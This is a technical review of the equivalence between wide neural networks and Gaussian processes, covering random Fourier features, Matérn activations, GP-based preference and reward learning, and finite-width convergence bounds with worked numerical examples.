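The simplest case is inputs of length 1. Any kernel that depends only on distance is then a function of the dot product c = x·x′, because the squared distance is 2 − 2c. According to *Reverse Engineering the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2021), a network with one hidden layer, standard normal input weights and no biases can produce any kernel of the form Σ aₖcᵏ with non-negative coefficients. Its activation is a sum of Hermite polynomials (a standard set of polynomials for Gaussian variables) with weights ±√aₖ.

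For the squared exponential kernel, which is exp(c − 1) on these inputs, choosing every sign positive gives the activation φ(z) = exp(z − 1). The network matches the kernel exactly only for unit-length inputs. Doubling such an input raises the network's prior variance there from 1 to about 403. The exponential also has a heavy upper tail, so with Gaussian output weights in both networks, this one needs about eleven times as many units as a ReLU network to reach the same excess kurtosis.

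**Random Fourier features** remove the restriction on length. Rahimi and Recht (2007), in *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines*, wanted to speed up kernel methods on large datasets. They started from Bochner's theorem, by which every continuous stationary kernel is a mixture of cosine waves with non-negative weights. If k(x, x) = 1, those weights form a probability distribution over frequencies, the kernel's spectral density. Each hidden unit draws a frequency w from that density and a phase a uniformly between 0 and 2π, and computes

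h(x) = √2 cos(w·x + a)

The kernel is the average product of two such values. The product is cos(w·(x − x′)) + cos(w·(x + x′) + 2a), and the second term averages to zero over the random phase. By Bochner's theorem, averaging the first term over the frequencies gives k(x − x′). The model is therefore a network with one hidden layer, a cosine activation and input weights drawn from the spectral density. With random output weights of variance 1/H, it approaches the chosen GP over the whole input space.

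The squared exponential kernel needs Gaussian frequencies. For the Matérn family, Meronen, Trapp and Solin found that the frequencies follow a Student-t distribution with 2ν degrees of freedom, so the Matérn-3/2 kernel needs three degrees of freedom. Student-t weights have heavier tails than Gaussian weights, but the central limit theorem still applies because the cosine is bounded.

Rahimi and Recht draw the frequencies once and keep them fixed, so their kernel is an average over a finite sample. In a version with a sine and a cosine unit for each frequency, 1,000 frequencies give at least a 98.6% probability that the estimate for a given pair of inputs is within 0.1 of the true kernel. They then fit only the output weights, by ridge regression, which penalizes large weights. If the penalty equals the noise variance, the fitted function is exactly the posterior mean of a GP with the approximate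 kernel. Claim (b), that a trained network predicts what the GP would predict, therefore holds for this network as closely as its kernel matches the intended one.

The accuracy varied with the task. On census data with 18,000 cases, 500 frequencies gave an error of 5% in 36 seconds, while an exact kernel method gave 9% in 13 minutes. On forest cover data, 5,000 frequencies gave an error of 11.6% in 71 minutes, while the exact method gave 2.2% in 44 hours. Rahimi and Recht attribute gaps like this one to smooth waves being poor at memorizing local detail, which helps on some tasks.

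*Stationary Activations for Uncertainty Calibration in Deep Learning* (Meronen, Irwanto and Solin, 2020) derives an activation function for each member of the **Matérn family** of kernels. For smoothness ν = 3/2 and length-scale ℓ = 1, the activation is zero for negative z and proportional to z exp(−√3 z) for positive z, so it rises from zero like a ReLU and then decays toward zero.

It is easiest to see why this works with one input variable and an input weight of 1. Changing the bias then slides the activation curve along the line. If the biases covered the whole line evenly, averaging over them would mean integrating the product of the curve and a copy of itself shifted by r. For this curve, the integral is proportional to (1 + √3r) exp(−√3r), the Matérn-3/2 kernel.

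No probability distribution is uniform over an infinite line, so in practice the biases are Gaussian. The stationary kernel is then multiplied by the same kind of outer factors as in Williams's kernel for Gaussian bumps. By the formula in the 2020 paper, with a bias variance of 1 and ℓ = 1, the prior variance three units from the origin is only 5% of its value at the origin. The derivation also requires input weights of ±1, and Gaussian weights only approximate the kernel. The theoretical guarantee applies to infinitely wide networks with one hidden layer.

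Even so, changing the activation improved the uncertainty estimates of ordinary finite networks. In the 2020 paper, an image classifier was trained on five classes and then tested on ten. The researchers varied the activation in one added layer and estimated uncertainty by dropout, which switches off random units at prediction time. The spread of the outputs partly separated familiar from unfamiliar classes with Matérn activations, more so for less smooth kernels, but not with ReLU. The ReLU and Matérn-5/2 versions were both 97% accurate on the familiar classes, so an accuracy test would not have revealed the difference.

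More recent work fits the network to the GP numerically. Matsubara, Oates and Briol (2020), in *The Ridgelet Prior*, construct a weight distribution that approximates a chosen GP and prove error bounds for finite networks, but their experiments are only proofs of concept. Sendera, Sorkhei and Kuśmierczyk (2024), in *Revisiting the Equivalence of Bayesian Neural Networks and Gaussian Processes*, adjust both the weight variances and the shape of the activation. They minimize the 2-Wasserstein distance between the output distributions of the network and the GP at sampled inputs, which measures how far one distribution must move to become the other. A network with one hidden layer could fit a Matérn-5/2 GP well, but not by learning the activation alone.

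Sendera and colleagues tuned their networks on inputs between −3 and 3, and the match to the Gaussian process could break down outside that range. Activations built from sines and cosines with trainable frequencies preserved the match there. Sendera and colleagues also criticize the 2020 Matérn activation because restricting weights to ±1 makes the posterior hard to sample.

In their test on household electricity data, with about two million measurements, the network came closest to fully replacing a GP. Its test error was 0.0549, against 0.0566 for a standard large-scale GP approximation, and it also assigned higher probability to the test data. But they approximated the posterior over the weights instead of training a single network. A ReLU or tanh network with default initialization uses none of these methods, and Neal's theorem does not show that it has the chosen kernel.

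### A network that computes the GP directly

*Neural Networks: A Replacement for Gaussian Processes?* (2005), by Matthew Lilley and Marcus Frean, describes a different kind of network. It is recurrent, meaning that its units feed signals back to one another, and the units are linear. A Hebbian rule sets the strength of each connection in one step, based on the activity at its two ends. The network then settles into a state that gives the GP's prediction.

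Settling can replace matrix inversion in computing the posterior mean, which is cᵀa, where the vector a solves (K + noise variance × I)a = y. If a changes at the rate y − (K + noise variance × I)a, it stops changing exactly when it solves the equation. For example, with one observation, a prior variance of 1 and a noise variance of 1, a settles at y/2. Multiplying by a covariance of 0.5 gives 0.25y, as the exact formula does.

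The follow-up paper, *Implementing Gaussian Process Inference with Neural Networks* (2006), states that the network's predictions are identical to those of GP regression, and that recurrent connections allow a finite number of units to replace infinitely many. The construction does not use random weights or large widths, and the designer chooses the kernel in advance. A neural network can therefore replace a GP exactly, but this result does not justify replacing one with a trained feedforward network, whose kernel depends on its activation and initial weights.

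## Reward models built on Gaussian processes, 2005 to 2020

The GP that Burke and colleagues replaced in 2020 belongs to a line of reward models that began in 2005. A network that replaces one of these models has to preserve whichever parts of the posterior the system uses. Some systems needed only the expected reward, while others used the uncertainty to decide what to ask next.

### A Gaussian process prior on scores

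Chu and Ghahramani (2005), in *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes*, gave every item a hidden score and placed a GP prior on the scores. They assumed that a judge perceives each score with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ and picks the item that seems better. This gives the comparison likelihood

P(item 1 preferred to item 2) = Φ((f₁ − f₂)/(√2σ))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. It is an S-shaped curve much like the sigmoid in the Bradley–Terry model, but more convenient here, because its average over a Gaussian has an exact formula.

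A small example shows how one judgement changes the model. Take two images whose scores have prior variance 1 and covariance 0.5, and set the noise so that √2σ = 1. The lead of image 1 over image 2, d = f₁ − f₂, then has prior mean 0 and variance 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 1. If a judge prefers image 1, Bayes' rule makes the posterior density of d proportional to

Φ(d) × exp(−d²/2)

The first factor suppresses negative leads and leaves large positive ones nearly unchanged, so the product is skewed and no longer Gaussian. Chu and Ghahramani used the Laplace approximation, which replaces the product with a Gaussian that has the same peak and curvature there. The peak is where d = N(d)/Φ(d), where N is the standard normal density, which gives d = 0.51. The prior contributes 1 to the curvature at the peak and the comparison contributes 0.51, so the approximate variance is 1/1.51 = 0.66.

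The predicted probability that the judge would prefer image 1 again is Φ(0.51/√(1 + 0.66)) = 0.65, up from 0.5. The exact probability is 2/3. The exact posterior for the lead has mean 0.56 and standard deviation 0.83, and the Laplace approximation gives 0.51 and 0.81, so the error is small in this case.

With many items, the peak f̂ is the list of scores that minimizes

½ fᵀK⁻¹f − Σ ln Φ((f_winner − f_loser)/(√2σ))

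where K is the prior covariance matrix and the sum runs over all comparisons. Chu and Ghahramani proved that this function is convex, so Newton's method can find the minimum without getting stuck in a worse one. Let W be the matrix of second derivatives of the comparison terms at f̂, and let c be the list of covariances between the compared items and a new item t. Then

mean at t = cᵀK⁻¹f̂

variance at t = k(t, t) − cᵀ(I + WK)⁻¹Wc

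In the example, the two images get scores of 0.25 and −0.25. A third image with covariance 0.8 to image 1 and 0.4 to image 2 gets an expected score of 0.20, although nobody has compared it with another image. An image uncorrelated with both keeps a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

The error bars here also depend on the answers, unlike in GP regression with a fixed kernel. The exact posterior standard deviation of image 1's lead over image 2 is 0.75 if image 1 wins both of two comparisons, and 0.67 if each image wins one.

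Chu and Ghahramani tested the model on five datasets, training on 100 to 1,000 comparisons and predicting 20,000 others. They chose the kernel's settings and the noise level by maximizing the approximate probability of the training comparisons. The GP's error rates ranged from 12.1% to 17.8%, compared with 13.3% to 20.4% for a support vector machine, a kernel classifier with no posterior. The GP was significantly better on three of the five datasets.

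Later work offered other ways to handle the posterior. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, pointed out that the lead of one item over another is itself a GP on pairs of items. The covariance between the lead of u over v and that of u′ over v′ is

k(u, u′) + k(v, v′) − k(u, v′) − k(v, u′)

so any approximation for GP classification also works for comparisons. One such method, expectation propagation, fits a Gaussian factor to each judgement in turn. It is usually more accurate than Laplace but slower. Variational methods instead search a family of simpler distributions for the one closest to the posterior. According to Benavoli and Azzimonti (2026), in *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes*, researchers have since shown that the exact posterior is a "skew GP", a lopsided relative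 of the GP, and can sample from it efficiently.

All of these models give each item a single score, so they cannot represent a judge who consistently prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. *Learning Inconsistent Preferences with Gaussian Processes* (2022) removes this restriction. A neural reward model with one output per item has the same restriction.

### Rewards inferred from demonstrations

Levine, Popović and Koltun (2011), in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, put a GP prior on the reward in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations of behaviour instead of from comparisons. In their likelihood, an expert in state s takes action a with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)), where Q is the expected total reward after that action. The expert may therefore make mistakes, but is less likely to make those that lose more reward.

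The reward is a function of features of the state, such as the distance to the nearest police car. The kernel has a separate weight for each feature, and the algorithm adjusts the weights together with the rewards, so irrelevant features lose their influence. One test used a 32-by-32 grid of coloured objects. The true reward was positive where objects of two particular colours were both nearby, negative where only the first colour was, and zero elsewhere. With 16 or more demonstrations of eight steps each, an agent using the GP's reward behaved as well as one using the true reward. Methods that model the reward as a weighted sum of features did worse, since no weighted sum of distances can express that rule.

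On a simulated highway, the expert drove as fast as possible but slowed down near police. With discrete features, the GP was only modestly better than the other methods on the training highway, but much better on new ones. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that they chose tasks that are hard for linear rewards, and they expect linear methods to do about as well as the GP when someone already knows the right features.

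Their algorithm used only the posterior mean to predict rewards in new states. They suggested that the variance could support a "conservative" policy that avoids uncertain regions, or could show the expert where to give more demonstrations, but left both ideas to future work. A network that matched the posterior mean could therefore have replaced this GP, even if the network provided no variance. The benefits they measured came from a nonlinear reward and a kernel that learned which features matter.

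### Choosing the next question

In *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020) have a robot show a person two trajectories and ask which is better. Each answer carries at most one bit of information, so they use the posterior variance to help choose informative questions.

They ask the question with the highest expected information gain, a rule that Houlsby and colleagues had already applied to GP comparisons:

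gain = H(answer) − average over f of H(answer, given f)

Here H is the entropy in bits, which is 1 for a fair coin toss and 0 for a certain outcome, and the average is over reward functions drawn from the posterior. The first term is high when the model cannot predict the answer. The second is high when the two options are so close in value that even someone who knew the reward function could not predict the answer. A good question is therefore one whose answer the model cannot predict now but could predict if it knew the reward function.

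Suppose that three questions all have a predicted probability of 0.5, with the noise set as before. They differ only in the posterior standard deviation of the lead:

| Standard deviation of the lead | Expected information gain |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.005 bits |
| 1 | 0.28 bits |
| 3 | 0.67 bits |

In the first case, there is already enough data to establish that the options are about equally good, so asking again wastes the person's time. A rule that picks the question with the least predictable answer would not distinguish between the three cases. A point estimate has only one reward function, so the two terms in the gain are equal and the gain is zero for every question. A single trained network therefore cannot use the gain to choose questions, however accurate its scores are.

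The choice of approximation matters more for choosing questions than it did for predictions. On one classification dataset, Houlsby and colleagues found that the question chosen with the Laplace approximation carried about 41% less information than the best one, compared with about 7.5% less for expectation propagation. Bıyık and colleagues used Laplace because it is faster, so their results may understate how well the rule can perform.

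They first tested the method with simulated people in two environments. In one, described by four features, a car is cut off by another car. In the other, described by two, a robot knocks a falling capsule into a basket. The simulated person's true reward was either linear or quadratic in the features, and the models learned from up to 200 questions. When the true reward was quadratic, the GP predicted answers better than a linear model. When it was linear, the linear model learned faster but the GP caught up. The GP also learned faster from chosen questions than from random ones, but this result depends on the test set, which they built to contain varied trajectories. They note that random questions could look as good or better on a test set full of uneventful trajectories, because most random questions are about such trajectories too.

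In the user study, ten people taught a robot arm a version of mini-golf with eight targets. Each person privately assigned the targets scores from 2 to 9. The robot had no information about the scores or the targets' locations, and learned the reward as a function of the speed and angle of its shot. Each person answered 15 questions for each of three methods, plus five random questions for testing. The robot then played the best shot according to each learned reward, and the person rated it from 1 to 9.

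| Method | Accuracy on test questions | Rating of the best shot |
|---|---|---|
| GP, chosen questions | 0.74 | 6.9 |
| GP, random questions | 0.62 | 5.1 |
| Linear reward, chosen questions | 0.62 | 3.4 |

The GP with chosen questions did significantly better than both alternatives on accuracy and ratings. The accuracies are based on only 50 test answers, of which this GP predicted 37 correctly and each alternative predicted 31. The ratings are more informative because they concern what the robot does when it pursues the reward. A linear reward is always highest at the edge of the robot's range, so it cannot single out a target in the middle.

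None of the three methods was a neural network, so the study does not measure what would be lost by replacing the Gaussian process with one. In the journal version, *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning and Optimization*, Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2023) write that neural reward models typically need tens of thousands of comparisons. The gap between that figure and 15 questions is partly due to the tasks, since a reward that depends on two numbers is much easier to learn than one that depends on an image.

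### What a network would have to preserve

Between them, these systems drew four benefits from the GP:

- **A stated smoothness assumption.** Anyone can read the kernel's settings, criticize them and fit them to the data. A trained network also favours some functions over others, but nobody has to write down which.
- **Uncertainty that grows away from the data.** An item unlike any compared so far keeps its prior variance under a Matérn kernel, but not under every network's kernel.
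- **Efficiency with few comparisons.** The prior fills in scores for items that nobody has judged. A network has to generalize in a similar way to do as well from 15 answers.
- **A rule for choosing questions.** Information gain requires a joint posterior, because it depends on the covariance between two rewards as well as on their separate variances.

A network that matched the GP's posterior mean, claim (b), would keep the effects of the smoothness assumption and the efficiency on a given set of comparisons. The error bars and the rule for choosing questions also require claim (c). The joint posterior matters because comparisons do not determine the overall level of the reward. In the two-image example, the judgement reduces the standard deviation of the lead from 1 to 0.81, but that of each score only to 0.96. A network that added an independent error bar to each score would therefore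 overstate the uncertainty about which image is better.

### Computing cost

The usual argument for the replacement is cost. Exact GP computation on n distinct items takes on the order of n³ operations and has to store an n-by-n matrix. At eight bytes per number, the figures are:

| Distinct items | Operations | Kernel matrix |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1.25 × 10¹¹ | 0.2 GB |
| 50,000 | 1.25 × 10¹⁴ | 20 GB |

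A processor that performs 10¹¹ operations a second needs about a second for one such calculation with 5,000 items and about 20 minutes with 50,000. Fitting the model takes several such calculations. The mini-golf study, with 15 questions about pairs of trajectories, needed only a 30-by-30 matrix.

Computing time depends much less on the number of comparisons than on the number of items. Chu and Ghahramani stressed that 5,000 items allow about 12.5 million different pairs, but the matrix stays the same size however many pairs are compared. On a set of 201 documents, the computing time of their GP hardly changed as the number of comparisons rose from 100 to 1,000, while that of the support vector machine grew roughly with the square of the number of comparisons.

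Sparse approximations reduce the computation and memory needed for large numbers of items. They summarize the reward function by its values at M "inducing points", where M is much smaller than the number of items n, and use the kernel to infer all other rewards from those values. Computation then scales as nM² and memory as nM. With 50,000 items and 500 inducing points, that is 1.25 × 10¹⁰ operations, a ten-thousandth of the number needed for exact inference, and 0.2 GB of memory.

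Simpson and Gurevych (2019), in *Scalable Bayesian Preference Learning for Crowds*, used stochastic variational inference. Their algorithm draws a random batch of comparisons, updates a Gaussian distribution over the values at the inducing points, and repeats with a new batch. The memory and computation needed per step don't depend on the size of the dataset, much as in neural network training. With their settings of 500 inducing points and 200 comparisons per batch, each step takes an estimated 2 × 10⁸ operations.

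They tested it on judgements of which of two arguments is more convincing, using 1,052 arguments and 16,398 training comparisons from about 1,400 people. Each test set consisted of the arguments for one side of one topic, which were left out of training. A GP with one reward function for everybody predicted the consensus with 77% accuracy, and a version that also modelled individual tastes reached 79%. A few hundred inducing points gave most of the achievable accuracy, and adding more mainly increased the running time. In earlier work on the same data, the single-reward GP had outperformed a recurrent neural network of the time. Fitting the single-reward GP to another dataset, of 50,000 comparisons among 100 kinds of sushi, took one minute on a 12-core server.

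By 2020, computational demands alone were a weak reason to give up the posterior. High-dimensional inputs were a better one. Each argument in Simpson and Gurevych's data had 32,310 features, and distances grow with the number of features, so the covariances were almost zero until Simpson and Gurevych greatly increased the length-scales. Bıyık and colleagues avoided the problem by designing a few features by hand, and left learning the features together with the reward to future work. A camera image has thousands of pixels and no obvious short list of features. A network can learn features from the pixels, but its kernel then changes during training.

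## Deeper networks, weaker assumptions and the error at finite width, 2018 to 2026

Reward networks usually have more than one hidden layer and always have finite width. Between 2018 and 2026, researchers proved that deeper random networks also approach GPs, under conditions that most networks satisfy before training. They also bounded the error at finite width, but few of these bounds help an engineer choose a width.

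### The kernel of a deep network

A unit in a deep network adds up weighted outputs from the layer below before applying φ. This total is the unit's pre-activation. *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* works out the distribution of the pre-activations one layer at a time. Give each bias a variance of σ_b², and each weight a variance of σ_w² divided by the number of units that feed the layer. With Gaussian weights and d input variables, the pre-activations in the first hidden layer are exactly Gaussian, with covariance

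K⁰(x, x′) = σ_b² + σ_w² x·x′/d

If the first hidden layer is infinitely wide, Neal's theorem makes the pre-activations of the next layer a GP with some kernel K¹. If that layer is infinitely wide too, the same argument gives K², and so on up to the output. Each step uses the formula

Kˡ(x, x′) = σ_b² + σ_w² E[φ(z)φ(z′)]

where z and z′ are Gaussian with the variances and covariance that the previous kernel, Kˡ⁻¹, gives for x and x′. A network with L hidden layers has the kernel K^L.

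For ReLU units without biases and with σ_w² = 2, the variance stays the same from layer to layer, and a correlation of c becomes (1/π)[√(1 − c²) + (π − arccos c)c] in the next layer. The correlation between the outputs at two inputs then depends on their angle and on the number of hidden layers:

| Angle between inputs | 1 layer | 2 layers | 3 layers | 10 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
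| 90° | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| 180° | 0 | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.85 |

Adding layers to this network makes its outputs at different inputs more strongly correlated. With infinitely many layers, every correlation would be 1, and a random function would take the same value at all inputs of equal length. The number of layers therefore affects the prior as much as the choice of activation does.

### Widening all the layers together

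This derivation makes the layers infinitely wide one after another, so that each layer receives exactly Gaussian inputs. In a real network, every layer is finite, so the pre-activations in the second hidden layer are only approximately Gaussian, and its units depend on one another because they all receive the same first-layer values. The central limit theorem for independent terms does not apply to a sum over such units.

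Matthews, Rowland and colleagues proved in *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks* (2018) that the limit still holds when all the hidden layers widen together. The layers may grow at different rates, such as n units in one and n² in the next. The proof relies on the units within a layer being exchangeable, which means that reordering them does not change their joint distribution. It uses a 1958 central limit theorem that covers exchangeable terms if their dependence fades quickly enough.

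Their theorem assumes Gaussian weights and a continuous activation that satisfies the linear-envelope condition: for some constants c and m,

|φ(u)| ≤ c + m|u| for every u

Sigmoids and ReLU satisfy the theorem's condition, but an exponential grows too fast. The theorem therefore does not cover the activation exp(z − 1), which reproduces the squared exponential kernel on unit-length inputs with one hidden layer. In a second hidden layer, the squared output of such units would have an infinite average at every finite width.

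Hanin (2023), in *Random Neural Networks in the Infinite Width Limit as Gaussian Processes*, gave a proof with weaker conditions. It starts with Gaussian weights above the first layer:

1. Given the values in one hidden layer, the pre-activations of the next layer's units are independent Gaussians. Their shared variance is σ_b² plus σ_w² times the average squared value in the layer below.
2. This variance is random, because it depends on the weights further down. But it is an average over a whole layer of weakly dependent units, so it settles on a constant as the layer widens.
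3. A mixture of Gaussians whose variances all approach the same constant becomes Gaussian. The same argument works for the covariances between inputs.

Hanin then replaces the Gaussian weights with weights from another distribution and shows that the difference disappears in the limit. The weights must be independent and, apart from the scaling with width, identically distributed, with mean zero and finite moments of every order, and the biases must be Gaussian. The activation and its derivative may grow as fast as any polynomial, so the theorem covers φ(z) = z², which violates the linear-envelope condition.

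The distribution of the weights affects the limiting kernel only in the first layer, because each unit there adds up a fixed number of input variables and so need not be close to Gaussian.

Hanin's theorem also applies to the network as a continuous function over a bounded region, whereas Matthews and colleagues considered a countable list of inputs. The theorem therefore covers quantities such as the highest reward anywhere in the region, which matters for a system that searches for the best state.

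### Other architectures

Yang's *Scaling Limits of Wide Neural Networks with Weight Sharing* (2019) extended the limit to most standard architectures by writing a network as a "tensor program", a list of simple operations. *Quantitative Gaussian-Process Limits of Tensor Programs* (Agazzi, Mosig García and Trevisan, 2026) describes the basic version, in which each step either multiplies a vector by a random weight matrix or applies a fixed function to every coordinate. A network with one hidden layer takes three steps: multiply the input by the first matrix, apply φ, and multiply the result by the second matrix.

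Replacing every matrix product with a Gaussian vector gives the infinite-width limit. Products that use different matrices are independent. For two products Wh and Wh′, the covariance between matching coordinates is the average product of the matching coordinates of h and h′.

This rule handles networks that reuse weights, as a recurrent network does at every time step and a reward model does when it scores both items in a comparison. Transformers, the usual architecture for language models, need further operations for their attention layers. Agazzi and colleagues add these in an extended version.

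### Narrow layers and very deep networks

A network does not converge to a GP if one hidden layer stays narrow while the others widen. *Wide Neural Networks with Bottlenecks are Deep Gaussian Processes* (2020) shows that the limit is then a deep GP, in which the outputs of one GP are the inputs of another. Given the values in the narrow layer, the final output is Gaussian, but those values vary from one random network to the next.

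If a ReLU network with Gaussian weights and no biases has one hidden layer of k units, and all its other hidden layers are infinitely wide, the excess kurtosis of its output at a single input is 15/k. This is the same as for a network with a single hidden layer of k units, because in both cases the variance of the output, given the values in the k-unit layer, is proportional to the sum of their squares. Widening the other layers cannot reduce the excess kurtosis.

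Matthews and colleagues describe a narrow layer as one possible way to regain the hidden features that Neal saw disappear in the Gaussian limit.

Very deep networks can also fail to approach a GP. If all L hidden layers have H units, each layer multiplies the kurtosis of this ReLU network by 1 + 5/H. The excess kurtosis of the output is therefore 3[(1 + 5/H)^L − 1]:

| Hidden layers L | Width H | L/H | Excess kurtosis |
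|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.1 | 1.89 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 1.94 |

The excess kurtosis depends mainly on the ratio of depth to width, L/H. If both grow in proportion, with L/H fixed at 0.1, the excess kurtosis approaches 1.95 instead of zero. *High Probability Derivative Bounds for Random Tanh Neural Networks on a Hypercube* (Dick, Feischl and Zehetgruber, 2026) cites a separate analysis by Hanin in which the same ratio controls the size of the corrections to the infinite-width limit.

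Depth can still grow without limit if it grows slowly enough relative to width. *Wide neural networks with general weights* (Celli, 2026) proves this for non-Gaussian weights and any Lipschitz activation (one with bounded slope). The proof allows the depth L to grow in proportion to the cube root of log₂ H, where H is the width. That cube root rises only from 2.2 to 2.7 as the width goes from a thousand to a million. Celli says this restriction is not sharp in several special cases. For ReLU units with Gaussian weights and suitable variances, the error at one input is at most of order L/H.

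### What a Wasserstein bound guarantees

Wasserstein distances measure how close a finite network's output distribution is to that of its GP. They are defined by pairing each random network with a random draw from the GP and comparing their outputs. The 1-Wasserstein distance, W₁, is the smallest average gap that any pairing can achieve. The quadratic Wasserstein distance, W₂, is the smallest root-mean-square gap, and is never less than W₁. Both are in the units of the output, so if rewards have a standard deviation of 1, a W₂ of 0.01 is 1% of that standard deviation.

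A small W₁ guarantees that averages of smoothly varying quantities are nearly the same under the network and the GP. For example, the comparison loss −log σ(r₁ − r₂) changes by at most √2 times the distance the pair of rewards (r₁, r₂) moves. If the network's distribution over such pairs is within 0.01 of the GP's in W₁, the average loss on that comparison over untrained networks is within 0.014 of the average over functions drawn from the GP.

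The guarantee is weaker for events with sharp boundaries. Rounding a Gaussian variable to three decimal places moves it by at most 0.0005, but the rounded variable always falls in a set of values that the original takes with probability zero. The total variation distance between the two variables, which is the largest difference in probability over all events, is therefore 1. Convex distance is a compromise that takes the largest difference over convex regions only, such as the set of reward pairs with r₁ > r₂.

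The stated rate also depends on whether a result concerns a distance or its square. If W₂ shrinks as 1/√H, then W₂² shrinks as 1/H, so the same theorem's rate can look faster in squared form. All rates below are for unsquared distances.

### Error rates at a fixed set of inputs

Basteri and Trevisan (2022), in *Quantitative Gaussian Approximation of Randomly Initialized Deep Neural Networks*, gave explicit bounds on W₂ for Gaussian weights and any number of layers. With Lipschitz activations, their bound shrinks as 1/√H.

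At a single input, the error is smaller. Favaro, Hanin and colleagues proved in *Quantitative CLTs in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) that both W₁ and total variation distance shrink as 1/H, and that no faster rate is possible. This agrees with the excess kurtosis, which also shrinks as 1/H. For several inputs, they proved a rate of 1/√H in convex distance and conjectured that the true rate is 1/H.

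Trevisan (2023), in *Wide Deep Neural Networks with Gaussian Weights*, proved a 1/H bound on the Wasserstein distance between the network's outputs and the GP's values at any finite set of inputs, provided the limiting covariance matrices are invertible. This condition excludes sets where the GP's value at one input is an exact linear combination of its values at others. When the matrix is singular, the best known rate is still 1/√H. *Quantitative convergence of trained single layer neural networks to Gaussian processes* restates Trevisan's theorem in a simplified form with the slower rate, which understates the result.

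Trevisan also bounds the error in the exact Bayesian posterior if the likelihood is a bounded Lipschitz function of the outputs on a finite training set. The comparison likelihood meets this condition, so the result covers a Bayesian reward network conditioned on comparisons, but not one trained by gradient descent.

The error is harder to bound when the weights are not Gaussian. *Finite-Dimensional Gaussian Approximation for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) gives a W₁ bound that shrinks only as H^(−1/6) for networks with one hidden layer. Celli improved this rate to 1/√H at a single input, and obtained the same rate in convex distance for several inputs under further conditions on the activation and the covariance matrix.

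For tensor programs with Lipschitz activations, the bound of Agazzi and colleagues is a constant times the sum of 1/√H over the hidden widths H, so the narrowest layer contributes the most. With widths of 100 and 10,000, the sum is 0.1 + 0.01 = 0.11, and making the second layer infinitely wide would reduce it only to 0.1.

### Bounds for whole functions

A system that maximizes a reward may choose a state outside any list fixed in advance. A bound for the whole function can cover such states because it limits the largest gap between the network and the GP anywhere in a region, but it is harder to prove than a bound at a fixed list of inputs.

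*Gaussian random field approximation via Stein's method* (2023) gave the first such bound for networks of any depth with Lipschitz activations. For one hidden layer of H units and inputs on a sphere in d dimensions, the bound shrinks slightly more slowly than H^(−1/(8d − 2)). In three dimensions, halving it therefore requires more than four million times as many units. Favaro and colleagues improved the rate to H^(−1/8) for smooth activations and inputs in a ball, and their bound also covers the function's derivatives.

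Wiederhold, Ayday and Ghoshdastidar (2026), in *Lifting Finite-Sample Gaussian Approximation of Wide Neural Networks to Functional Convergence*, proved that networks with one hidden layer and a polynomial activation converge at a rate of 1/√H on any closed and bounded set of inputs. They start from a bound on a grid of inputs, measure the error per input so that it doesn't grow with the number of grid points, and refine the grid until it fills the set.

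The restriction to polynomial activations is serious. With a quadratic activation, for example, the network can compute only quadratic functions, however many units it has. Wiederhold and colleagues' argument does not extend directly to ReLU or tanh, and they expect a slower rate for such activations.

The exponent determines how much wider a network must be to halve its error bound:

| Result | Setting | Distance | Rate | Width multiplier to halve the bound |
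|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trevisan | Fixed inputs, invertible covariance | W₂ | 1/H | 2 |
| Basteri and Trevisan | Fixed inputs | W₂ | 1/√H | 4 |
| Wiederhold and colleagues | Whole function, polynomial activation | W₂, largest gap | 1/√H | 4 |
| *Finite-Dimensional Gaussian Approximation for Deep Neural Networks* | Fixed inputs, general weights | W₁ | H^(−1/6) | 64 |
| Favaro and colleagues | Whole function, smooth activation | W₂, largest gap | H^(−1/8) | 256 |

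### Why the constants matter

A rate describes how quickly a bound shrinks as the network widens, but not how large it is at any particular width. A bound of C/√H reaches 0.01 at 10,000 units if C is 1, and at 100 million if C is 100. In many of the theorems, C is only known to exist, and its value is not given.

The bound of Basteri and Trevisan is an exception. Wiederhold and colleagues give its constant for one hidden layer as

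C = √( E‖ω²hhᵀ − K‖² / λ )

where h is the list of one random hidden unit's values at the chosen inputs, and K is the kernel matrix without the output bias. The symbol ‖·‖² means the sum of the squared entries of a matrix, and λ is the smallest positive eigenvalue of K.

For a single input and a ReLU unit with a standard normal pre-activation, h² has mean 1/2 and variance 5/4, so C is √5 times the output's standard deviation and the bound on W₂ is 2.24/√H standard deviations. An approximation based on the kurtosis gives about 1.5/H as an estimate of the actual distance.

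| Target W₂, as a share of the standard deviation | Width that guarantees it | Estimated width needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 500 | 15 |
| 1% | 50,000 | 150 |
| 0.1% | 5,000,000 | 1,500 |

For the stricter targets, an engineer who relied on the guarantee would build a network hundreds or thousands of times wider than necessary. The estimates in the last column are for one input and are rough at small widths.

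**Similar inputs** can make the guarantee much worse. Suppose the ReLU network's outputs at two inputs have variance 1 and correlation 0.99, as they might for consecutive frames of a video. The eigenvalues of K are 1.99 and 0.01, and the small one raises C to about 45. Guaranteeing W₂ ≤ 0.1 for the pair then requires about 200,000 units. If the two inputs were identical, C would be 3.2 and 1,000 units would be enough. The larger requirement comes from the method of proof, since the network doesn't become less Gaussian when two inputs differ slightly.

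The bound also depends on the number of inputs, n. For polynomial activations, Wiederhold and colleagues show that C grows at most as √n, so the bound is proportional to √(n/H). The bound is useful for 50,000 images together only if the width H is well above 50,000. For other activations, C can grow faster because λ may shrink as the inputs become more crowded.

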